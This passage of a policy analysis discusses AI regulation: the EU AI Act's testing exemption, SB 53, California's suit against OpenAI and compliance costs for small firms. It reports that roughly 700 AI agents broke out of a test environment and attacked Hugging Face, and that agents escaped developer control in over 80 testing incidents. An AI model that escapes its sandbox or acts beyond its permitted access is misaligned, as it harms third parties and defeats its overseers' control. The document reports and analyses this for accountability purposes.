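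It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. This argument is stronger if the tested model was already on the market or closely related to one that was. If the exemption applies, the Act gives the EU no power to fine a developer whose unreleased model attacks another company.

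The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

### California's case against OpenAI

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

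California has instead used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

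On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to the community. The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

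An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million users whom the company had misled, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the money.

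### How well companies follow their own frameworks

The best-known allegation of an SB 53 breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it had complied, and that the framework's wording required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but announced no finding.

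Vague wording in a framework thus gives the developer room to argue that it never promised anything specific.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies did not give a number for how much risk they would tolerate, or say what capabilities would make them pause development.

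The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people.

Both assessments came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether the companies now comply. Their criteria are also stricter than the law. A company can score 20% without breaking the law, because SB 53 does not require numerical limits on risk.

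### Do the duties produce documents or safety?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Fortune that SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it. Other laws are open to similar criticism. Illinois will have auditors check procedures rather than models, and much of the EU's regime for high-risk AI consists of records that providers keep themselves. A company could hire more people to write these documents without making its models safer.

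One reply is that the documents let outsiders see when a company breaks its commitments. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of this only because the company had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. The documents also give legislators evidence for later rules, as *Trust but Verify* argues. Records can also help victims in court, particularly because, under the Product Liability Directive, a product is presumed defective if the company withholds evidence.

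The Hugging Face case supports both sides. OpenAI had a published framework, and its models still broke out of a test environment. If the complaint is accurate, most of the incidents became known only because the state had the power to demand information. Published documents are therefore most useful when an authority can check them against what happened inside the company. Such checks require staff, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

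Liability may lead engineers to write fewer candid warnings if they know that their risk assessments could end up in court. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for test results and samples of a model's output, which are harder to soften with cautious wording than a written judgement.

The laws are too new, and there are too few frontier developers, to measure whether the duties reduce harm. The criticism is strongest against laws that require neither outside tests nor access for officials. It is weaker against the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which let the Commission examine models directly.

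### The cost for small firms

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small firm's income. The most detailed public estimates of these costs under the AI Act come from a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. The researchers listed the tasks the proposed law would require, estimated the hours each would take, and multiplied the hours by wage rates. They concluded that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

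The initial cost would be 10–17% of annual turnover for a recruitment software company with a turnover of €2 million, and about 0.003% at most for the €10 billion firm.

The Commission's own impact assessment gives lower figures for a single product. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and the conformity assessment €3,000 to €7,500, together 5–9% of the system's cost. The two sets of figures are compatible because the Commission's figures leave out the cost of building a quality management system from scratch. Both sets are advance estimates based on the 2021 proposal, which differs from the final law.

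Legislators have tried to reduce the burden on small firms, which can run a simpler quality management system. For high-risk systems, their maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage, so the recruitment company would face at most €60,000 (3% of €2 million) instead of €15 million. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments, summarised in a Council of the EU document, extended such relief to somewhat larger firms. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities may not fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline.

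A lower fine does not make compliance cheaper for small firms. They often lack a lawyer who can tell them which duties apply, and the free online tools for this are unreliable. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such tools, including one from the Commission. It tested the eight that use questionnaires on six invented cases, such as a CV screening system and a spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

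The reports usually gave a risk category and a list of duties, but often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer. Many recommendations merely restated the law. The tools also covered risk categories better than data governance, robustness and cybersecurity, the duties most likely to require engineering work. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools may create "a false sense of compliance". The study did not follow real firms, so it does not show how many have made mistakes by relying on them. But one of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so even a small error rate could affect many firms.

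The objection about cost is therefore persuasive for the EU's high-risk rules but weak for the laws on frontier models, which cover few small firms. Exempting small providers from the high-risk rules would go too far, since a biased recruitment tool harms an applicant just as much if a ten-person company made it. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for small firms that modify models, while keeping them liable for any harm. That would reduce paperwork without leaving injured people to bear the losses from a defective product. Finished technical standards would also help, because small firms could follow a published method instead of paying consultants to devise one.
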